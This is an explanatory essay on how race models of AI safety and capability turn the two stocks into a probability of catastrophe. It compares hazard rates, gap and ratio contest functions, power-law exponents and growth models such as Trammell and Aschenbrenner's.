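# How models of AI safety and capability turn the two into a probability of catastrophe

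## What a risk function is and why modellers have to assume one

A safety-capability race model is a simplified mathematical description of AI development. In the model, the power of AI systems and the means of keeping them safe both grow over time, and the chance of a catastrophe depends on how the two compare. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers use such models to ask whether slower development, a pause or more safety research would lower that chance, and by how much. The catastrophe is usually human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

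The capability stock, C, is a single number for how capable the most advanced AI systems are, and it grows over time. The safety stock, S, is the equivalent number for the accumulated results of safety research and safeguards. Each stock has a law of growth, which sets how fast it rises. The risk function gives the risk of catastrophe from C, S and sometimes the speed of progress. Modellers have some data on how capability grows, but nothing comparable for the risk function. The capability data include the finding, used in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

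*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a very simple risk function, from a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an argument about racing to artificial general intelligence. The "safety range" is the capability level that a developer can build or deploy safely, and the "capability frontier" is the level it has reached. Safety research raises the range, and general AI research raises the frontier. Deployment is safe if and only if the range is above the frontier. This risk function has only two values, safe and unsafe, so it gives no probability until someone decides how bad the unsafe side is.

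*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that risk depends on how far capability, C, exceeds safety, S. Two firms each choose a development speed between zero and one. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and C is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, also between zero and one. There is no risk while C is at or below S. Once C exceeds S, disaster arrives at a rate that never falls as the gap, C − S, grows. If g is 0.4, for example, the gap widens by 0.6 per unit of time when the leading firm develops at full speed. If that firm pauses when the gap is 1.2, safety takes three units of time to catch up, and the risk continues until it does.

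Modellers decide separately what to weigh the resulting risk against, so two of them could share a risk function and still recommend opposite policies. Fudenberg and Koh weigh disaster against the firms' profits, whereas Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs it against the length and quality of life of people now alive.

### One-off probabilities and hazard rates

Some models apply the risk function once, when someone builds or launches the critical system, which gives a one-off probability of disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a one-shot game by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues that is summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), firms compete to be first and can cut safety to improve their chances. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, and is 30 percent when that level is 0.7 on a scale from zero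 to one. Capability is not part of the risk function, but it affects the risk indirectly by influencing who wins and how much safety the firms give up.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, also uses a one-off probability. He puts the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe at 50 percent, and supposes that each year of work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) lowers that chance by about one percentage point. A superintelligence built in 2042 would then carry a risk of 30 percent. Because all the AI risk falls on the date the superintelligence is built, waiting adds risk only through other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. McAleese concludes that delay reduces total risk as long as those dangers add less than about one percentage point a year.

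Other models let the catastrophe arrive at any time. They use a hazard rate, λ, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and from it the probability of catastrophe in that period, P:

H = ∫ λ dt

P = 1 − e^(−H)

The exponential comes from multiplying chances of survival. In a very short interval dt, the world survives with probability 1 − λ dt, and the product of all these factors over the period is e^(−H). Gan works through an example with a hazard rate of 0.01 a month. Over twelve months H is 0.12, so P = 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe in March rules out a first catastrophe in June. Conversely, if P is 75 percent, then e^(−H) is one quarter, so H = ln 4, about 1.39.

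Cumulative hazard, H, is easier to work with than probability because hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added, but it can also cause confusion. A safety measure that halves the hazard rate throughout cuts the probability of catastrophe from 11 to 6 percent if H was 0.12, and from 75 to 50 percent if H was 1.39. The second cut is proportionally smaller, so the measure looks weaker, though its effect on the hazard is identical. A hazard rate can also exceed one. In Gan's scenario it reaches 1.20 a month at the end of an unregulated takeoff, and a month at that rate would carry a probability of about 70 percent. One-off risks can be added to H as well. A single launch with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe adds ln 2, about 0.69.

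A modeller also has to decide when to stop adding up risk. Gan stops once AI surpasses top human experts, assuming that the danger ends there, for example because an AI of that level that is still under control can help align its successors. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) adds up risk over an infinite future, so in its model humanity has a chance of long-term survival only if the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough for H to stay finite. The choice affects how the speed of AI progress changes the total risk, because a danger that ends at a milestone ends sooner if AI reaches the milestone sooner.

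### The takeoff period and two kinds of acceleration

The takeoff period is the time AI takes to go from one stated capability level to a much higher one. Takeoff speed here means the length of that period, so a fast takeoff is a short one. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, measures the period from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding, to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its worked example, this takes 1.5 years at full speed.

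The length of a takeoff is a crude summary because it leaves out how the pace changes. On the 18-month path that Gan builds from this example, the capability index takes about 15 months to rise through the first half of its range and about 3 to rise through the second, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in those last 3 months. An 18-month takeoff at an even pace could carry a quite different risk.

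A more serious ambiguity is what speeds up. In a balanced acceleration, everything that affects the risk speeds up by the same factor, so each capability level arrives with the same safety stock as before. If everything moves twice as fast and risk accrues per month, H halves, because every dangerous stage lasts half as long. If risk accrues per advance, H stays the same. Alternatively, capability alone may speed up, so that each capability level arrives with less safety stock than before.

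Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the outcome depends on whether safety speeds up along with technology. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, a safety index multiplies the danger by (1 + t)^(−2), and the hazard rate is the product of the two. With k = 1/2, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−3/2), which adds up to H = 2 over all future time and gives a probability of catastrophe of about 86 percent. If everything happens twice as fast, H falls to 1 and the probability to 63 percent. If instead the safety index keeps its original schedule and k rises to 3/2, the hazard rate becomes (1 + t)^(−1/2), its sum grows without limit, and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner did not estimate these numbers from data, and they offer the example as a limit on their own more optimistic result, which holds only when technology and safety speed up together.

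Whether a faster takeoff is balanced depends on how safety grows. Calendar-paced safety grows with elapsed time, regardless of capability. Fudenberg and Koh assume this when they fix g. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a lab that devotes a constant share of its computing power to safety gains 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month, or 1.03 a year, which multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by 0.36. At that rate, an 18-month takeoff ends with 1.55 units, a 9-month takeoff with half as much, and a 36-month takeoff with twice as much.

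Capability-paced safety grows in step with capability, so a faster takeoff speeds it up too. If the same lab always gained 1.55 units of safety over the full climb in capability, the final system would be equally well protected whether the climb took 9 months or 36.

There are arguments for both. Laws, institutions and human researchers need time, and *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing also shortens the period in which AI systems at any given level can contribute to safety research. But AI systems increasingly do research themselves, and the AI Futures Project argues that time late in a takeoff is worth much more than time early on, because smarter AIs can then help with alignment and governance.

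That argument alone does not show that safety is capability-paced. Suppose a month of safety research becomes ten times as productive at some high level of capability. A takeoff that passes through that level in half the time still gets half as many of those productive months. Safety is fully capability-paced only if whatever shortens the takeoff also speeds up safety research in the same proportion. Cheap AI labour might do this if developers put enough of it into safety, but a breakthrough in training methods with no use in safety research would not.

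Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model links the two stocks differently. Technology makes society richer, and a richer society gives up more consumption for safety, so faster growth leads to stricter policy sooner. This depends on governments responding well, and they say that bad enough policy can reduce or overturn the benefit.

### Where the shape comes from

Engineers can estimate the hazard rate of an aircraft part by counting failures over many hours of flight. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe of the kind these models describe, because none has happened and nobody could collect more data after the first. The AI Futures Project likewise argues that regulators can't rely on evaluation after the fact when a single failure is irreversible, so it would have outside assessors judge the risk in advance. Survival so far is also weak evidence, because years without catastrophe at low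 capability are compatible with almost any rule for what happens at high capability.

The two stocks also have no natural units. Gan sets capability at 0 for the Automated Coder and 1 for the expert-surpassing AI at the end of the takeoff. Another modeller could square that index without changing the ranking of systems. A system halfway along the scale would then score 0.25, and "risk is proportional to capability" would mean something else. Safety is even harder to measure, because nobody knows how to add a new interpretability method to a well-run safety institute. A rule that subtracts S from C, or divides C by S, gives a definite answer only once someone has fixed both scales.

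One solution is to measure safety by its effect on the hazard rate. Gan defines the stock of safety knowledge, which can be called "protection" (Z), so that adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to it halves the hazard rate. We would still need to know how much protection a month of research adds, which Gan acknowledges nobody has measured.

So modellers choose a shape, some more openly than others. McAleese lists reasons why his curve might bend: early alignment work may pick the easy problems, the number of researchers may grow, and their work may become more relevant as superintelligence approaches. But he guesses that the curve is roughly straight. *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a forum post on when to launch a superintelligent system, assumes that the launch risk falls exponentially. The two assumptions give similar risks at first. If both curves start at 50 percent and initially fall by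 one point a year, the straight line gives 30 percent after 20 years and the exponential about 34. After 50 years, they give zero and 18 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose their formula to meet three reasonable requirements. The hazard rate must rise with technology if policy does not change, society must be able to lower it without becoming poorer, and safety spending must have diminishing returns. Many formulas would meet these requirements, and in an appendix they extend their main results on risk from existing technology to a more general class. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth under advanced AI, tries two shapes. In one, the hazard rate rises without limit with the logarithm of consumption, and in the other it levels off at a ceiling.

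Modellers still have to assume the shape of the risk function when they fit a model to expert judgment. Gan sets the overall level of hazard so that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example", and Gan also notes much lower judgments, including medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Even if everyone agreed on 75 percent for an 18-month takeoff, that would fix the height of the curve at only one speed. Whether a 9-month takeoff is more or less dangerous would still depend on the assumed shape.

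Published models disagree about whether slower development lowers risk. McAleese estimates that each year of delay lowers AI risk by about one percentage point. The later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), finds that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". In Gan's racing model, the answer depends on how danger varies with capability. In the main scenario, where danger rises steeply with capability, an extra month of delay at full speed lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.08. If the danger before any protection is instead the same at every capability level and accrues only with time, slower development raises the cumulative hazard, even though safety research is as productive as in the main scenario.

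Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how quickly safety research responds when capability speeds up, and evidence could in principle narrow it. The rest comes from the shape each modeller chose for the risk function. Any claim that a fast takeoff is dangerous, harmless or safer is therefore worth checking under a different risk function, to see how much of it still holds.

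## Gap or ratio: two ways to compare safety with capability

A risk function that uses both stocks has to compare them, and the two simplest ways are to subtract one from the other or to divide. The gap form depends on C − S, and the ratio form on C divided by S. The result then has to go through a curve that keeps it between zero and one. The standard curves are:

Ratio form: P = C^k / (C^k + S^k)

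Gap form: P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − S)))

P is a one-off probability here, for example the chance that launching a system of capability C ends in catastrophe when the safety stock is S. In both formulas, P rises with C, falls with S and equals 50 percent when C equals S. The positive number k sets how steeply P responds to changes in C and S. When k is very large, both curves approach a jump from zero to one where C passes S.

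The formulas are easier to compare as odds, the chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of avoiding it. In the ratio form, the odds are (C/S)^k, so doubling C multiplies them by 2^k. In the gap form, the odds are e^(k(C − S)), so adding one unit to C multiplies them by e^k.

Suppose C starts at 10 and S at 5. The table uses k = 1 in the ratio form and k = 0.1 in the gap form, which give similar risks at the start.

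| Growth of the stocks | C | S | Ratio form | Gap form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 5 | 67% | 62% |
| Both double | 20 | 10 | 67% | 73% |
| Both double twice | 40 | 20 | 67% | 88% |
| Both gain 10 | 20 | 15 | 57% | 62% |
| Both gain 30 | 40 | 35 | 53% | 62% |

If C starts at twice S and both stocks double twice, the odds of catastrophe stay at two to one in the ratio form. But the shortfall grows from 5 units to 20, so the risk in the gap form rises from 62 to 88 percent. If both stocks grow by equal amounts, the risk stays constant in the gap form and falls in the ratio form. Two modellers could therefore agree on every value of C and S but disagree about whether the world is getting safer.

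### Borrowing from the economics of contests

Both formulas come from economists' models of contests, in which two or more sides put effort into winning something, such as a war, a lawsuit or a government favour. A contest success function gives each side's chance of winning based on every side's effort. Gordon Tullock used the ratio form in his work on rent-seeking, and it became the usual choice. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) proposed the gap form as an alternative and compared the two. To turn either into a risk function, a modeller treats capability as effort on the side of catastrophe and safety as effort on the side of survival.

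Some models of AI races already use contest success functions, but they use them to determine who wins. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) sets each developer's chance of winning equal to its share of all developers' total performance, which is the ratio form with k = 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two countries competing to build superintelligence, uses the gap form, applying a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the front-runner's lead in capability. In that model, the risk of catastrophe depends only on the winner's safety policy.

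Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both formulas from axioms, or general properties that a contest might have. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, match each formula with a change to both efforts that doesn't affect the chances of winning. For the ratio form, the change is multiplying both efforts by the same number, and for the gap form, it is adding the same amount to both. For example, multiplying the starting stocks of 10 and 5 by ten leaves the risk at 67 percent in the ratio form but raises it from 62 to 99 percent in the gap form. Adding 100 to each starting stock instead leaves the risk at 62 percent in the gap form but lowers it from 67 to 51 percent in the ratio form.

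To see why, suppose the odds of catastrophe are f(C)/f(S), where f is some increasing function. If multiplying C and S by the same number never changes the odds, f must be a power function, x^k. Multiplying both by ten, for example, multiplies the top and bottom by 10^k, which cancels. If adding the same number to C and S never changes the odds, f must be an exponential, e^(kx). Adding ten to both then multiplies the top and bottom by e^(10k), which also cancels.

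But writing the odds as f(C)/f(S) is already an assumption. Skaperdas justifies it mainly by the axiom that the contest between any two sides does not depend on the efforts of a third. Here there are only two sides, catastrophe and survival, so the axiom imposes no restriction. The invariances can still determine whether a modeller should use the gap or the ratio, but they don't determine the curve. For example, Jia and colleagues describe another gap form, the probit, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution. There are also compromises between gap and ratio, and *New contest success functions* (2014) derives all the formulas that satisfy a mixture of the two invariances.

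Jia and colleagues also show how both formulas can arise from random error, an explanation that is easier to relate to AI. Suppose a catastrophe happens when the actual danger a system poses exceeds the actual protection its safeguards provide, and C and S are estimates of these. If each true value is its estimate plus a random error with the same spread at every level, the chance of catastrophe follows a gap form. If those errors have an extreme value distribution, the curve is exactly logistic. If each true value is instead its estimate multiplied by a random factor, the ratio form can arise. Exponentially distributed factors give P = C/(C + S), which is the ratio form with k = 1. In both cases, a low k corresponds to large errors.

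The choice then depends on how evaluators' errors change as systems become more capable. The gap form fits better if they misjudge very capable systems by about as many units as weak ones, and the ratio form fits better if they misjudge both by about the same percentage. I expect errors to grow with a stock that grows many times over, which favours the ratio form, but nobody has a record of such errors to check this against.

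Hirshleifer had two reasons to doubt that the ratio form suits every contest. In the ratio form, a side that makes no effort loses everything as soon as its opponent makes any. He thought this unrealistic for war, since a country that surrenders may not lose everything. He also argued that extra forces help an army most when the two sides are nearly equal, which fits the gap form because its curve is steepest at that point, while the ratio form's curve never is.

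His point about war has a counterpart in AI. Some people think an advanced AI might be safe even if nobody had worked on safety. The ratio form rules this out, because the risk is 100 percent whenever S is zero and C is not. In the gap form with k = 0.1 and S at zero, the chance of survival is 27 percent if C is 10 and about 2 percent if C is 40.

The value of extra safety work depends on the steepness of the curve. If C is 50, the first unit of safety is the most valuable in the ratio form with k = 1. It lowers the risk from 100% to about 98%, while the fiftieth lowers it by only half a percentage point. In the gap form with k = 0.1, the first unit lowers the risk by 0.07 of a percentage point and the fiftieth by 2.5 points. When safety is far behind capability, extra safety work therefore looks worthwhile in the ratio form but almost useless in the gap form until safety has nearly caught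 up.

Part of Hirshleifer's case against the ratio form does not apply to AI risk. He calls it a crucial flaw that the ratio form never allows peace between two rational opponents, because if neither side makes any effort, the smallest effort raises a side's chance of success from 50 to 100 percent. That objection concerns opponents who choose their efforts in response to each other, whereas capability in these risk functions is a stock, not a player choosing its effort.

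### What the invariances assume about AI

For AI, the invariances are claims about the world rather than conventions about units, because the axioms hold k fixed while the stocks really grow. In a mere change of units, k can change too. If we switch to units a tenth of the size, every C and S becomes ten times as large, and dividing k by ten in the gap form keeps the risks the same.

The ratio form assumes that multiplying both capability and the safety stock by ten leaves the risk unchanged. This would be true if each unit of capability needed its own share of testing, monitoring and research. The gap form assumes that a system with C = 1,005 and S = 1,000 is exactly as risky as one with C = 10 and S = 5. This would be true if all the danger came from the last five units of capability, which nobody yet knows how to make safe, and those units were no more dangerous at C = 1,005 than at C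 = 10.

I find both assumptions hard to believe over a wide range, because they leave out the level of capability. An AI system that can barely write an email can't cause human extinction, whatever the gap or ratio between its capability and its safeguards. A far more capable system might be able to, so a flaw in its safeguards would matter much more.

The problem is most obvious when both stocks are near zero. At C = 0 and S = 0, the gap form gives a 50 percent chance of catastrophe in a world with no AI. The ratio form gives zero divided by zero, which economists set to one half by convention. Just above zero, the ratio form can give almost any probability. The risk is 67 percent if C is 0.02 and S is 0.01, but 33 percent if the two are swapped. If S is exactly zero, any C above zero, however small, makes the risk 100 percent.

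Part of the problem is that both formulas treat the two sides alike, which is why equal stocks give a 50 percent risk. There is no particular reason to expect this symmetry between capability and safety, though it may be reasonable for two similar lobbyists. Jia and colleagues describe a version that gives the sides different weights, for contests in which one side has a natural advantage. If safety had 999 times the weight of capability, the odds of catastrophe would be 999 times lower, and the gap form would give a risk of 0.1 percent when both stocks are zero.

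But the risk would then be 0.1 percent wherever C equals S, for a superintelligence as well as for a very weak system. In the ratio form, the weight doesn't lower the spam filter's risk, which is still 100 percent when S is zero. A modeller who thinks the same gap or ratio becomes more dangerous as capability rises needs a risk function that also depends on the level of capability.

### Unsolved problems or effort per unit of danger

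The best argument for the gap form is that danger comes from unsolved problems. Suppose C counts the safety problems that a system raises and S counts those that researchers have solved. Then C − S problems remain, and any of them could lead to disaster. If C and S both quadruple, the number of unsolved problems rises from 5 to 20, and it would be odd to say that the risk had not changed.

This argument supports a hazard rate that rises with the gap, but not specifically the logistic curve. If each open problem adds 0.01 to the annual hazard rate, the rate is 0.05 at the start and 0.20 after two doublings. The chance of catastrophe within a year rises from about 5 to 18 percent, assuming the stocks stay constant during that year. When C is at or below S, there are no open problems and no risk, which also removes the absurd result at zero.

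Fudenberg and Koh use a gap form of this general kind. Their hazard rate can jump as soon as capability passes safety, and after that each extra unit of gap adds no more to the hazard than the one before. Diminishing increases might make sense if the most serious problems cause most of the harm, but the increases could also grow if several small flaws combine into a disaster that none could cause alone. Their model also shares the assumption about levels, since a leading firm that advances exactly in step with safety faces no risk, however capable its AI becomes.

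The main objection to the gap form is that subtraction needs a common unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a "capability–control gap" as AI's capabilities minus society's capacity to control them, but warns against treating it as a measurement. The paper notes that putting two unrelated indices on a scale from zero to one does not make them comparable, and that the choice of scales and weights affects both the size of the gap and how fast it appears to change.

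In the gap form, the exchange rate between safety and capability can even determine whether the risk rises or falls. In the example where both stocks double twice, one unit of safety offsets one unit of capability, and the risk rises from 62 to 88 percent. If one unit of safety offsets three units of capability instead, the gap goes from 10 − 15 to 40 − 60, and the risk falls from 38 to 12 percent. In the ratio form, the same change in the exchange rate lowers the risk from 67 to 40 percent, but the risk still stays constant as the stocks double.

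A modeller can avoid the exchange rate by measuring safety in units of capability, as Carlsmith's toy model does with its "safety range". The subtraction then makes sense, but someone still has to work out how far the range extends, which involves much of the difficulty of measuring safety.

Sienicki and Sienicki also object to reading too much into a gap even when its units are sound, because it may widen and still be within a safe margin, or stay constant at a size that is already unsafe. Improvements elsewhere can also hide a missing safeguard when only a single total is reported. That last objection applies equally to the ratio, because five excellent safeguards may not make up for the absence of a sixth.

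The case for the ratio form is that risk depends on safety effort per unit of danger. A hospital with twice as many patients needs about twice as many nurses to give the same care, and a shortfall of five nurses matters less in a large hospital than in a small one. Similarly, if more capable AI does more things in more places, maintaining the same level of oversight may take proportionally more work.

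Jensen and colleagues use this idea for the risk of disaster as well as for the race. Each developer in their model splits its computing power between performance and safety. The odds that it avoids a disaster are

s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

where X is the computing power it spends on safety, p is the performance of its system, and A, α and θ are constants. The chance that it causes a disaster is 1/(1 + s). When θ is 1, s is safety output divided by performance. In one of their cases, θ is 1 and both performance and safety output grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, so doubling both budgets leaves the risk unchanged. Other values of θ let the risk rise or fall as both budgets grow.

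Their evidence for these power laws is that neural networks' performance improves with computing power in roughly this way, as do scores on some safety benchmarks, though they say there is far less research on safety. This evidence is about how fast performance and safety scores grow, so it doesn't show that the odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to the ratio between them.

The hospital comparison is also weak because a research result, unlike a nurse's care, can protect any number of AI systems at once. If someone finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, developers can use it on a thousand of them. Safety research might then keep risk constant while growing more slowly than capability. On the other hand, an unsolved problem does not become less dangerous because researchers have solved many others. The ratio form puts the risk at 52 percent when researchers have solved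 91 of 100 problems and at 50.2 percent when they have solved 991 of 1,000, even though nine problems remain unsolved in both cases.

### The form depends on the units

Choosing between the gap and the ratio is partly a choice of units, because a ratio of levels is a gap of logarithms. Dividing the top and bottom of the ratio formula by C^k gives

P = 1 / (1 + (S/C)^k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ln C − ln S)))

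This is the gap form with ln C and ln S in place of C and S. Doubling a stock adds ln 2 to its logarithm, so when both stocks double, the gap between their logarithms stays the same. The ratio form with capability and safety measured on ordinary scales is the same model as the gap form with both measured on logarithmic scales.

This matters for the measures of capability now in use. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons instead. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time.

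OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Between these two models, the ECI rose about 19 percent, from 126.2 to 150.0, in Epoch AI's table of September 2026. The 50 percent time horizon rose 61-fold, from 3.5 to 214 minutes, in the January table from METR (2026).

Suppose the safety stock equalled GPT-4's capability, so that the risk was 50 percent, and then stayed the same until GPT-5. With k = 1, the ratio form gives a risk at GPT-5 of 54 percent if the modeller measures capability by the ECI and 98 percent if by the time horizon.

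Here there is good reason to reject the 54 percent. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that ECI values are meaningful only for comparing models. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50, GPT-4 would score 26.2 and the ratio form would give a risk of 66 percent, but the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would still be 23.8 points. The ECI can therefore support a gap form but not a ratio form.

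Time horizons have a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that one is 61 times another. Gaps between them are less useful. GPT-5's time horizon was about three and a half hours longer than GPT-4's, and a gap form would treat a later increase from 1,000 to 1,003.5 hours as equally large.

The ECI suits the gap form and the time horizon suits the ratio form, but the two combinations give nearly the same risk function. Epoch AI reports that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. In a gap form with k = 0.1 per ECI point, a 5-point gain multiplies the odds of catastrophe by e^0.5, or 1.65. In a ratio form with k = 0.72, a doubling of the time horizon also multiplies the odds by 1.65. The two forms therefore give similar risks, as long as the modeller converts the safety stock in the same way. The correspondence is only rough, since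 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the ECI rose by about 4 points for each doubling of the time horizon.

The same conversion turns linear growth into exponential growth. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. At 5 points per doubling, the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year. If safety research is reported to grow steadily while capability grows exponentially, the difference may come from the scales used to measure them rather than from the research.

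Benchmarks also show what it would take to put two different quantities on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the ECI, which is a gap form. A model's expected score on a benchmark is a logistic function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope that corresponds to k. Because many models have taken many of the same benchmarks, a statistical fit can estimate capability, difficulty and slope together. The slopes vary a good deal. To raise its expected score from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, where the slope is 0.21.

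METR's method is a ratio form in the same sense. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of the time that humans take on each task, so a model's odds of success depend on its time horizon divided by the length of the task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that using human task time ties a model's ability to something outside the test. The ECI has no such outside reference, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret. A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean more danger, since a system that can do a week-long accounting task may be less dangerous than one that can do a one-hour hacking task.

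Even if researchers had a record of catastrophes to fit a risk function to, it would not by itself settle the choice between gap and ratio. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that for an ability scale of this kind, any transformation that keeps scores in the same order gives an equally valid model. Researchers could replace every ECI score and benchmark difficulty x with e^x and use ratios instead of gaps without changing the predictions. Data can only test a gap or ratio formula together with a particular scale, so "risk depends on the gap between capability and safety" is not yet testable. "Risk depends on the gap in ECI points" comes closer, but nobody has a way to measure safety in ECI points.

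## Power laws that weigh capability and safety differently

A modeller who wants the ratio form to take account of the level of capability can give each stock its own exponent:

λ = λ₀ · C^ε / S^β

Here λ is the hazard rate, λ₀ is a constant that scales it, and ε (epsilon) and β (beta) are positive exponents. If the exponents are equal, the hazard rate depends only on the ratio C/S. If ε is 2 and β is 1, the hazard rate is ten times as high at C = 20 and S = 10 as at C = 2 and S = 1, although C is twice S in both cases.

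Like the ratio form, the formula breaks down when S is zero, so a modeller has to start from some positive stock of safety.

### What the exponents measure

Each exponent is an elasticity, the economists' term for the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 percent change in another. If ε is 2, a 1 percent rise in capability raises the hazard rate by about 2 percent, however high capability already is. If β is 0.5, a 1 percent rise in the safety stock lowers the hazard rate by about half a percent, and halving the hazard takes four times as much safety. For stocks that grow steadily, the growth rates combine in the same way:

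growth rate of λ = ε × growth rate of C − β × growth rate of S

When both stocks grow at the same rate, the hazard rises if ε exceeds β and falls if β exceeds ε. Each doubling of both stocks multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε − β). The table starts from a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year.

| ε | β | Hazard after both stocks double once | After five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
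| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.05% | 0.003% |

To keep the hazard steady, the safety stock has to grow ε/β times as fast as the capability stock. With ε = 2 and β = 1, the safety stock must quadruple every time the capability stock doubles.

Long-term survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard, H, stays finite, so a steady hazard is not enough. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and falls by 2 percent a year, H over all future time is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, and the probability of catastrophe is 39 percent.

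The exponents depend on the scales used to measure capability and safety, as does the choice between gap and ratio. Replacing C with its square, for example, halves ε, so an ε that exceeded β may no longer do so. Economists partly avoid this problem by measuring both sides in output, so that one unit of safety costs about as much as one unit of consumption.

### A growing economy that buys safety

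The 2020 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, uses a power law of this kind. In its model, a society divides its workers among making consumer goods, making safety goods, and doing research to improve each. The hazard rate rises with total output of consumer goods raised to the power ε and falls with total output of safety goods raised to the power β.

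If the whole economy doubles and the division of labour stays the same, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε − β). When ε is larger than β, bigger economies carry greater annual risks, all else equal, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises the model. But as people grow richer, they care less about extra consumption and more about surviving to enjoy what they have, so they move a larger share of workers into safety.

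With moderate parameters, risk then follows an inverted U. Aschenbrenner named this after the Kuznets curve in environmental economics, in which pollution rises and later falls as a country gets richer. But if ε is far above β, catastrophe is inevitable even under the best policy, because society can't move workers into safety work fast enough to offset the growth in danger.

*Summary*, a forum post on a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, reports his objection to this argument. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. If so, consuming less and spending more on safety might not make a society much safer.

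The 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner puts technology into the hazard rate directly:

λ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

A is the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume. Society consumes a share x of this, so consumption is c = Ax. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The constant δ̄ (delta-bar) sets the overall level of risk.

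Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this model withstands Thorstad's criticism. It addresses his point about where the danger comes from, but it still assumes that giving up a given share of consumption lowers the hazard by the same percentage at every level of technology. Someone who doubts that spending reduces technological risk could doubt this too.

### Why β has to exceed α

This is the general power law with technology as capability and 1/x as safety. 1/x is 2 if society keeps half of its possible consumption and 4 if it keeps a quarter. When A and 1/x grow at the same rate, consumption stays constant. The rule for equal growth rates therefore implies that a society can become safer without becoming poorer only if β exceeds α.

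If α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard when society consumes all the gains. If society instead keeps its old consumption and spends all the gains on safety, x falls to one half and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × ¼ = ½.

If the exponents are swapped, so that α is 2 and β is 1, the hazard doubles each time technology doubles, even if society spends all the gains on safety (4 × ½ = 2). To keep the hazard constant, society would have to cut x to a quarter at each doubling, which would halve its consumption. Consumption would fall towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation. They therefore assume that β is greater than α. This assumption makes survival possible, but they offer no measurement of either exponent to support it.

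### When a planner starts to pay for safety

β > α means only that society can make itself safer. Whether it does so depends on what it wants, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the decision to a planner who weighs people's consumption against the risk of losing everything. The planner discounts the future and may care quite little about the distant future.

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly the utility of consumption flattens. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility approaches a ceiling. When γ is below 1, each doubling adds more than the one before.

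The planner weighs the utility lost by giving up another 1 percent of consumption, c, against the resulting fall in the hazard rate, λ. The lost utility is proportional to c^(1 − γ). The hazard rate falls by β percent, which is worth β × λ × v on the same scale, where v is the value the planner puts on civilisation's future.

At first, technology and the hazard are low and the cost exceeds the benefit. The planner gives up nothing, and the hazard rises with A^α. As technology advances, there is more danger to remove and a better future to protect. Once the benefit matches the cost, the planner gives up just enough consumption to keep them equal, which means that

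λ = c^(1 − γ) / (β · v)
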